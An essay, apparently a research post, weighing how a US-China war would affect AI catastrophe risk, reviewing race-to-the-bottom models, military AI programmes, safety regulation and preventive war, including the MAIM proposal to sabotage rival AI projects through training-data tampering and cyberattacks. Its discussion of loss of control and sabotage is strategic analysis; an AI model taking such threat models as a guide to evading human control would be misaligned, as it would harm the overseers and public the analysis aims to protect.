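Suppose AI risk is 10% in peacetime, and a war delays advanced AI by two years and ends all cooperation between the United States and China until after advanced AI arrives. By McGuire's guesses, that cooperation could remove 40% × 75% × 65%, or 19.5%, of the risk. Losing it would add 1.95 percentage points, raising AI risk to 11.95%, an odds ratio of 1.22.

Now suppose each extra year of preparation multiplies the odds of catastrophe by $s$. The two effects cancel when

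$$1.22 \times s^2 = 1, \qquad s \approx 0.905.$$

The war therefore lowers AI risk if each year of delay cuts the odds by more than about 9.5%, and raises it if each year cuts them by less.

| Cut in the odds per year of delay | AI risk after a two-year delay and lost cooperation | Delay needed to offset lost cooperation | Delay needed if the harder race doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.5% | 9.9 years | 34 years |
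| 5% | 10.9% | 3.9 years | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 8.0% | 0.9 years | 3.1 years |

The last column covers everything that makes the race harder, including secrecy, military pressure and lost cooperation. If together they double the odds, each year of a two-year delay has to cut the odds by 29% to offset them, which seems like a large reduction. For lost cooperation alone, the break-even cut is 9.5% a year, or about 5% if peace would have brought only half of the possible cooperation.

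Nobody has measured how much a year of delay is worth, and a wartime year is probably worth less than a peacetime one. Safety researchers need computing power too, and a government might move it to military projects. Algorithms would also keep improving during the shortage, so AI could advance unusually fast once new chips arrived, leaving less time to study each new generation. An agreed slowdown in peacetime would provide the same two-year delay without these problems or the deaths.

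The same method gives a rough test of whether chips could outweigh the rest of McGuire's estimate. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 7%. If each year of a two-year delay cuts the odds by 10%, that chance falls to 5.7%. Multiplying the reduction by the 37% chance of an invasion gives about 0.46 points. This is nearly three times the corrected AI term of 0.17 points, with the opposite sign, but only half the 0.9 points that McGuire attributes to nuclear war. Greenblatt's argument is stronger for existential risk, because the nuclear term shrinks to about 0.02 points on Ord's assumptions. The delay outweighs that if at least 4% of AI catastrophes are existential.

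### When a delay is worth having

How much a delay can reduce AI risk depends on how high that risk is. A two-year delay that cuts the odds of an AI catastrophe by 10% a year, without harming cooperation, lowers AI risk by 5.2 points if it starts at 50%, by 1.7 points if it starts at 10% and by 0.19 points if it starts at 1%. Delay also adds risk if safe AI would protect humanity from other dangers, because people would live with those dangers for longer. Ord's figures for all hazards other than AI add up to about 9 points over a century, or 0.18 points in two years. If advanced AI would have ended all those hazards immediately, the delay barely lowers total risk when AI risk is 1%, even before counting the harder race.

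Timelines matter because a two-year delay adds proportionally more preparation time when advanced AI is close. As a simple illustration, suppose the odds of catastrophe are inversely proportional to the number of years people have to prepare, counted from the outbreak of war. If advanced AI was three years away at that point, a two-year delay multiplies the odds by 3/5, or 0.6. If it was 25 years away, the delay multiplies them by 25/27, or 0.93. If lost cooperation multiplies the odds by 1.22, the benefit of the delay outweighs that harm only if AI was less than about nine years away. If the harder race doubles the odds, the threshold falls to two years.

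A war is most likely to lower AI risk if it begins a few years before advanced AI, while developers still need many more chips. If advanced AI is only months away, developers may already have most of the chips they need, in which case losing next year's supply would hardly slow them down. If it is decades away, both the delay and the harder race may have faded by the time it arrives, because the fabs would be running again and the two governments might be cooperating.

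With a median of five years to advanced AI, the chance that such a war comes first is also fairly low, at about 10%. Suppose it breaks out with three years to go and peacetime AI risk is 10%. If the war only ends cooperation, the delay outweighs that loss and AI risk falls by 2.5 percentage points. If the war also intensifies the race enough to double the odds of an AI catastrophe, AI risk rises by 1.8 points despite the delay. Multiplying by the 10% chance of war gives a contribution between −0.25 and +0.18 points. An estimate for a Taiwan war should therefore allow odds ratios both below and above 1. There is much less reason to go below 1 for a war that leaves the fabs running.

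## Rivalry while advanced AI is being built: racing, military development and safety rules

A war that leaves the chip factories running can still raise AI risk by changing how people build advanced AI. Developers might race, giving up safety for speed. Armed forces might take over more of the work and do it in secret. Governments and companies might drop rules meant to keep dangerous systems out of use. All of this already happens to some extent in peacetime, so war's contribution is only the increase it would cause.

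### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of a race to the bottom in AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everybody with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works as intended.

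A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins safely if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if it is 1. The model also depends on $\mu$, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is small, the teams have similar abilities and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

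Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. To win, the second team would have to set its safety $\Delta$ below the leader's level $s$, which would give it a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win gives it $(1-e)s$. The second team therefore stays out as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

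The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to 1, that keeps the second team out of the race. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. The leader always wins in this version, and the danger comes from a close rival forcing it to choose a lower safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the average risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, when they know only their own, and when they know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give the following risks.

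| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because $\mu$ and $e$ have no agreed real-world values. The direction of each effect is more useful. More enmity never lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once $\mu$ exceeds about 3.8.

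A great-power war would presumably raise enmity, but it could also reduce the number of teams if each government merged its companies into one national programme. In the table, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk from 44% to 33% if teams know only their own capability, and from 45% to 42% if they know everyone's. The model assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile, so it can't represent American companies that fear each other less than they fear China. If the companies were already fairly friendly, merging them would reduce the risk less. Whether war makes AI more dangerous in this model therefore depends on how it changes the number of teams as well as enmity.

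Armstrong and colleagues also mention, but do not model, enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Leaving it out seems reasonable for companies, but less so for governments at war with each other.

### Luck and mistaken beliefs

Real races involve luck, and a team with a slightly higher score doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model for two competing states. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

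$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose two states are level and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning goes from 50% to 52% if $m$ is 1, to 65% if $m$ is 6 and to 88% if $m$ is 20. Cutting corners is tempting only when it buys a real advantage, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

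The effect of information also depends on how much luck matters. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and riskier when it is above 6. A state that learns it is far behind gives up, but two rivals that learn they are close see that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. Wartime secrecy would therefore tend to raise the risk early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and lower it near the end, when the remaining steps are clear.

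AI may already be closer to the second case. Rendall and colleagues say the dominant approach of the past decade steadily improves performance by using more data and computing power. If a country can reliably get a better system by buying more chips, small advantages matter and the race is fairly decisive. That would make the last few years before advanced AI the worst time for hostility to rise.

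Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. This fits AI better, since a company in second place can also lose control of a system. States then invest less in safety, because some of the benefit of their precautions goes to a rival. In the version where states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and enmity is 0.9, the safety level falls by up to 45% when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

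A state's beliefs about its rival can matter more than the rival's actions. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by exaggerating their arsenal. In response, the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

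Rendall and colleagues worry about a similar mistake over AI. In their October 2026 article, they argue that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that nothing yet resembles the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. American policy doesn't consistently fit the story either, since the government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But China could start racing if it comes to believe the United States is.

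Their case is persuasive about what China says and does openly, but weaker about what it might be doing in secret. Critics of a pause also point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan is better evidence of commercial competition than of a national race, and American companies have the same goal.

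Some Americans think the safest response is to get further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment. This agrees with the model in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its rival is far behind. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others, which found that a larger gap lowers the risk if enmity is low and raises it if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. A large American lead might therefore reduce the risk in peacetime but increase it during a war. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the American government cares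 enough about safety to give up some of its lead, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

### Whether fear of catastrophe would stop a race

One might expect governments to slow down once they understand that AI could kill everybody. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear would not deter two countries that are already racing. Let $V$ be the value of AGI to the country that deploys it first, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe and $D$ the cost of a catastrophe to each country. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

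$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

Both countries suffer the same catastrophe, so the term $(1-\pi)D$ cancels when a country compares leading with following. It prefers to lead whenever $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. But leading has a positive expected value only if $V$ is greater than $(I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a country whose $V$ falls there deploys AGI even though it expects a net loss.

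For example, suppose AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. A country will deploy AGI if it is worth more than 1.1, but deployment is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than 12.2. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the first threshold is still 1.1 but the second rises to 112. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range of AGI values in which both countries behave self-destructively.

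The cancellation depends on an assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability $q$, and that otherwise nothing happens and the waiting country gets 0. A country then prefers to deploy only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With the first set of numbers, the threshold is 1.1 if the rival is certain to deploy, 6.7 if there is a 50% chance that it will, and 12.2 if it is certain to wait. The size of the catastrophe matters again once waiting might prevent it. War could do harm by persuading each government that the other will never wait.

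Distrust of a rival's engineers makes this worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, deploying first appears to prevent an expected loss of 5. That outweighs the deployment cost of 1 even if AGI is otherwise worthless. Tan calls this apparent benefit the "saviour premium", and it is largest for those who fear a catastrophe most. Both countries may reason this way, but at least one would be wrong about whose AGI is safer.

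*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that self-interest could lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each state either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses may still win eventually, with no chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth $1 - W$ and a catastrophe is worth $-C$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. The parameter $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

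Their formulas give two thresholds for $C$. Above the first, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. Above the second, each state would pause even if the other raced. The thresholds for two equally capable states are as follows.

| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | A mutual pause is stable if $C$ is at least | A state pauses even against a racing rival if $C$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
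| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. War could turn the pause into a race without changing anybody's view of how dangerous AI is. In this model, that would raise the risk of catastrophe from zero to 15%. But if the states were going to race anyway, the war would add no risk in this way.

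A large lead can also prevent a joint pause. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 in a winner-takes-all race, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader pauses even against a racing rival if $C$ is at least 1.4, but the laggard joins the pause only if $C$ is at least 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing, because the pause gives the laggard a rare chance to catch up.

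The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's model, a country that waits loses the prize and still faces the same danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes the danger from a state's own AI and leaves it some chance of winning. Their assumption is more plausible early in development, when each side could inspect the other and see that neither is about to finish. Tan's is more plausible in the final weeks, if neither side can check what the other is doing. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leader slow down while its rival is far behind, but expects a sprint once the rival gets close. A war would probably end any inspections, which would make Tan's assumption more realistic.

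There is little evidence from real AI policy for either model. Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about existential risk. The cancellation argument predicts this, but it would also happen if the two governments didn't believe the warnings. Roussel and colleagues cite growing concern since 2023 among researchers, the public and governments, which should raise the perceived value of $C$. That is a reason to expect more interest in a pause, but they give no figure for how large governments currently think $C$ is.

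### Military development

Military control can make AI development more dangerous in ways these models omit. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Commanders may also accept accidents that a company's lawyers would not. They may deploy a system before engineers finish testing it, for fear that the enemy might deploy one first.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had the first two problems. Its scientists worked in closed cities, which most maps left out and even Soviet citizens could not enter. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said fear of the United States catching up encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. By their count, an anthrax leak from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 100 people. The superpowers were not at war with each other, so tension alone can produce a secret and careless programme.

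The Manhattan Project is a wartime example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken less risk if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. A military programme can therefore stay reckless after the original reason for haste has gone, which matters if a war ends a few years before advanced AI arrives.

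Neither case measures how much more dangerous war is than tension. The two programmes used different technologies under different governments, and the Soviet one had the worse accident even though it ran in peacetime.

Some critics think military use of AI is already lowering safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning established methods of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West's main concern is the use of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, in weapons and military decision-making. They contrast today's developers with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people.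 A 10% chance of an AI disaster that killed everyone would expose each person to a risk of death a thousand times that yearly limit.

Starr's work is also evidence against a simple link between rivalry and carelessness, because he and his colleagues developed their standards during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Armed forces have reasons to be cautious as well. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that hurried adoption would leave weaknesses in American systems that China could exploit, and a general who understood this might insist on more testing. They regard existential risk from AI as speculative, so their argument is better support for the claim that military pressure causes accidents than for the claim that it leads to a permanent loss of human control.

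It is also unclear whether a government project would be more likely than private companies to lose control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of losing control as high both if the US government races to dominate AI and if companies continue with little regulation. It rates the risk of war as higher in a government race, but the risk of misuse by terrorists and others as lower, because fewer people would have access to the technology. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments on a scale of low, middle and high, so two "high" ratings could hide a large difference. They still suggest that someone already very worried about commercial AI development should not expect military control to make loss of control much more likely.

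### Safety rules in the United States and China

Rivalry with China is now a common argument in American AI policy. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan was titled *Winning the Race*, and the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Rendall and colleagues count the administration among those who oppose AI regulation partly because the United States might fall behind. In September 2026, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls for an AI slowdown.

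These statements show that officials use rivalry as an argument, but not that rivalry caused the policy. A government that dislikes regulation might have loosened the rules anyway and found another justification. In early 2025, for example, the administration dismissed most federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety, as part of cuts to recently hired staff across the government. Competition with China doesn't explain that decision, and losing AI experts would hardly help the United States win a race. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation. Some of what looks like tension between states may therefore be commercial interest.

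Governments also created safeguards while relations with China were tense. In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues see a steady trend towards taking loss of control seriously. The American reversal in 2025 makes that trend look less steady, but a change of government explains its timing better than the rivalry does, since the rivalry existed before and after the reversal.

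Evidence from companies has the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave AI companies in summer 2025 for their plans to manage existential risk. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D. Meta and xAI failed, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek, which scored zero. Companies in both countries were poorly prepared, but the grades don't show whether this was due to international rivalry, competition for customers or indifference. Tan also cites OpenAI's disbanding of its team working on the safety of future superintelligent systems in May 2024. Departing safety researchers complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority, which points to competition between companies more than to rivalry with China.

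In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the AI race. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

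Competitors who call for common limits are behaving much as the race models predict, since each company may prefer a slower race but have little reason to slow down alone. Their calls show that leaders can recognise the danger and ask for rules while still competing. The calls are weaker evidence that anyone will slow down, especially since David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

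The evidence on China is more limited. Rendall and colleagues cite a December 2025 article in *Nature* about China's plan to lead the world on AI regulation. The plan fits their view that China is not sacrificing safety to win a race, but a government can promote regulation abroad and still neglect the most extreme risks at home. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's scores suggest that Chinese companies, at least, had not prepared for those risks by mid-2025.

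Even hostile countries have some reason to help each other with safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing would be much harder during a war, when each side would suspect the other's advice and worry about helping its enemy build better weapons. A war that ended such sharing would add to AI risk even if neither government changed its own safety rules.

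### What fighting would add

Much of the danger from racing is already present, so an estimate of war's contribution should start from today's level of competition and hostility.

| Mechanism | What already happens without war | What a great-power war could add |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Companies compete for customers, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China | Greater enmity, and less trust that a rival would keep to a pause |
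| Military development | Armed forces adopt commercial AI, sometimes in secret | Pressure to deploy systems early, and more tolerance of accidents |
| Safety rules | Officials and companies cite rivals when they oppose regulation | Emergency exemptions from rules, and an end to cooperation on safety |

War might also reduce some of these dangers. A government that took control of its AI companies could stop them from competing with each other, restrict access to dangerous systems and impose testing requirements that it could not get through a legislature in peacetime. That would depend on whether it saw AI as a threat to itself or mainly as a weapon against its enemy.

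Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates how much the starting level of hostility matters. With two teams that know only their own capability, and $\mu = 2$ as before, the risk of disaster is 19% at an enmity of 0.5, 30% at 0.9 and 33% at 1. Suppose 0.5 represents ordinary commercial competition, 0.9 today's tension and 1 a great-power war. Tension then multiplies the odds of disaster by about 1.9, and war multiplies them by only another 1.2. If AI risk is 10% under today's tension, these multipliers would put it at about 5.6% without the tension and 11.4% with a war. Tension would account for 4.4 percentage points, while a war would add 1.4 if it happened. If the chance of war before advanced AI is one in ten, war's expected contribution would be 0.14 percentage points.

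If today's enmity were only 0.5, a war that raised it to 1 would multiply the odds by about 2.2, increasing AI risk from 10% to 19.4%. Its expected contribution would be 0.9 points, nearly seven times as much. The more hostile the great powers already are, the less a war can worsen the race, at least in a model where enmity can't exceed 1. If war could push governments beyond that point, so that they preferred a shared disaster to defeat, this calculation would understate its effect.

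Nobody knows which of these starting points is closer to the truth. The race models show which way the risk moves under given assumptions, and the historical cases show that secrecy and haste have led governments to accept serious dangers. No published study appears to have measured how war, tension or commercial competition affects AI risk. Researchers could measure some of the steps, such as whether companies shorten their safety tests after a competitor releases a better model, but they would still have to estimate how much a shorter test raises the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Without better evidence, an odds ratio of 1.2 for a war's effect on the race is as defensible as one of 2, and anyone who chooses the higher figure should explain what fighting would change that tension has not already changed.

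## Wars started because of AI

AI could cause a war as well as become more dangerous because of one. If a government expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless, it might start a preventive war before the AI is finished. If that war caused a nuclear winter from which civilisation never recovered, both AI and war would have caused the catastrophe. Someone who estimates the risks from AI and war separately could count that catastrophe twice.

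### Why rational governments fight

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its result should both prefer to agree on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what could prevent such an agreement. One cause is a commitment problem, where both sides would like a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it. Another is private information, where each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. The paper also considers indivisible stakes, such as a holy site that the two sides can't share.

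*Rationalist Explanations for War* treats only commitment problems and private information as major causes of war. It gives less weight to indivisible stakes because most disputes involve several issues, so governments can trade one for another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that governments could even draw lots for a prize they can't divide. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, since drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result.

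Commitment problems matter most for AI. Suppose two evenly matched states are dividing something worth 100, each expects a share equal to its chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 20. A state that attacks now can expect 50 − 20 = 30. If its rival is certain to build an AI system that makes resistance hopeless, waiting is worth nothing. The rival could promise it 40, which would leave both better off than a war, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it had the AI. If the state puts the chance of ending up helpless at $x$, attacking pays when

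$$50 - 20 > 50(1-x), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x > 40\%.$$

If war would cost 45, the threshold rises to 90%, and above a cost of 50 an attack never pays.

Owen Cotton-Barratt has applied Fearon's causes of war to a period in which AI automates research and military technology changes rapidly. Governments keep many promises today because others can punish them later for breaking them. A state that pulled far enough ahead could take control of the world and prevent any punishment, so a state that is falling behind might see war as its best option. If new weapons strongly favoured the attacker, even the leading state might strike to stop a rival from developing them.

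Cotton-Barratt also expects secrets about technology to become more numerous and more valuable. A government may be unable to demonstrate a new weapon on a small scale without letting its enemy study it and prepare a defence. He mostly agrees with Fearon about indivisible stakes, though he thinks AI might create new ones. He adds that leaders could start a war by mistake, because they would have no experience of anything similar and might misjudge technologies only a year away.

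Before considering these mechanisms, one might think such an upheaval is as likely to cut the risk of all-out war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Cotton-Barratt finds even that alarming, because the yearly risk is already low and reducing it further can't help much. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average risk is about five times the starting rate. Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century is about 0.05% a year, which would rise to about 0.25%. So not knowing whether AI will make war more or less likely is a poor reason to leave the estimated war rate unchanged.

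### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States succeeds.

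The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, but that contradicts the case for racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could well lose it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that nuclear weapons might not deter such an attack. A rival might gamble on a limited strike with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, since the United States would also want to avoid an all-out nuclear war. In the example above, the loss from war would be 20 if it stayed limited and more than 50 if it became all-out. A limited strike is tempting only if the attacker believes the war will stay limited.

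Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who justifies racing by assuming that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage must also accept that racing risks provoking an attack. They don't claim that the assumption is true. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through economies and armed forces has less reason to race and less reason to fear a preventive war.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things America's rivals might doubt: that AI can give any state dominance over its rivals, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. In the paper's example, a rival that gives each of these a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, puts the chance that all three are true at 34% and waits. At 80% each, the chance is 51% and the rival attacks. A modest amount of reassurance or added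 suspicion could therefore determine whether a rival starts a war.

Rivals are hard to reassure, though. A promise made today would have to bind a future government that may have different leaders and far more power. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties for breaking it, such as a damaged reputation, would be enough to hold that government to it. They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain or expect to catch up later, because a weaker promise may then be enough.

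### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants. If those failed, they could bomb the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

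Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the AI powers, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long. They suggest that governments keep the threats under control by making the steps of escalation clear, putting data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and agreeing not to fortify their AI projects. If this works, it produces a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

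On this account, a rival has a reason to attack whether or not the AI is safe. If its developers lose control of it, every country is in danger, and if they keep control, they can dominate other countries. So a reader who puts AI risk near zero still can't assume that AI won't cause a war.

Several critics think MAIM would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could measure a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, and might attack because of a misunderstanding. MAIM relies on both sides being ready to attack first, unlike Cold War deterrence, which relied on both being able to retaliate after an attack.

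Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state gains little by obeying the threat, because if it stops, it loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack.

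Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, but argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

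Abandoning Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) wouldn't remove the motive for sabotage. But it is harder to tell when a rival has crossed the red line than MAIM's defenders suggest, because AI is taking over research gradually. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up research varied widely with the method. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less information on which to decide whether to bomb a target.

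The critics' remedy conflicts with MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. Mazarr also recommends dispersing and hardening AI facilities, alongside promises not to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would see hardening as a provocation. If a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance, hardening without reassurance might lead the rival to attack sooner.

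Sabotage that never leads to fighting between great powers counts as tension, not as war.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues), Fearon doubts that advanced AI would give a state enough of a military advantage to justify a preventive war. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence. Such an attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, and nobody could test it in advance. The defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks, move its launchers at random or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

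Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. His argument is a strong reply to fears of conquest, but a government could still want to attack a rival because it feared the rival would lose control of its AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that become a threat in their own right.

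Leaders could also start a war over an advantage that AI would never have provided. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. But leaders who believe in AI's power would still have to decide that attacking is worth the risk. China, for example, might prefer to let the United States build advanced AI first, steal the results and concentrate on using them better. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, with no moment of strategic defeat approaching.

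RAND's most direct study of whether competition over advanced AI could lead to preventive war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It considers three ways this could happen and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms, but higher when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than when a rival wants to prevent one. A war to preserve a monopoly would begin after advanced AI exists, so it could not affect how carefully people built the first system.

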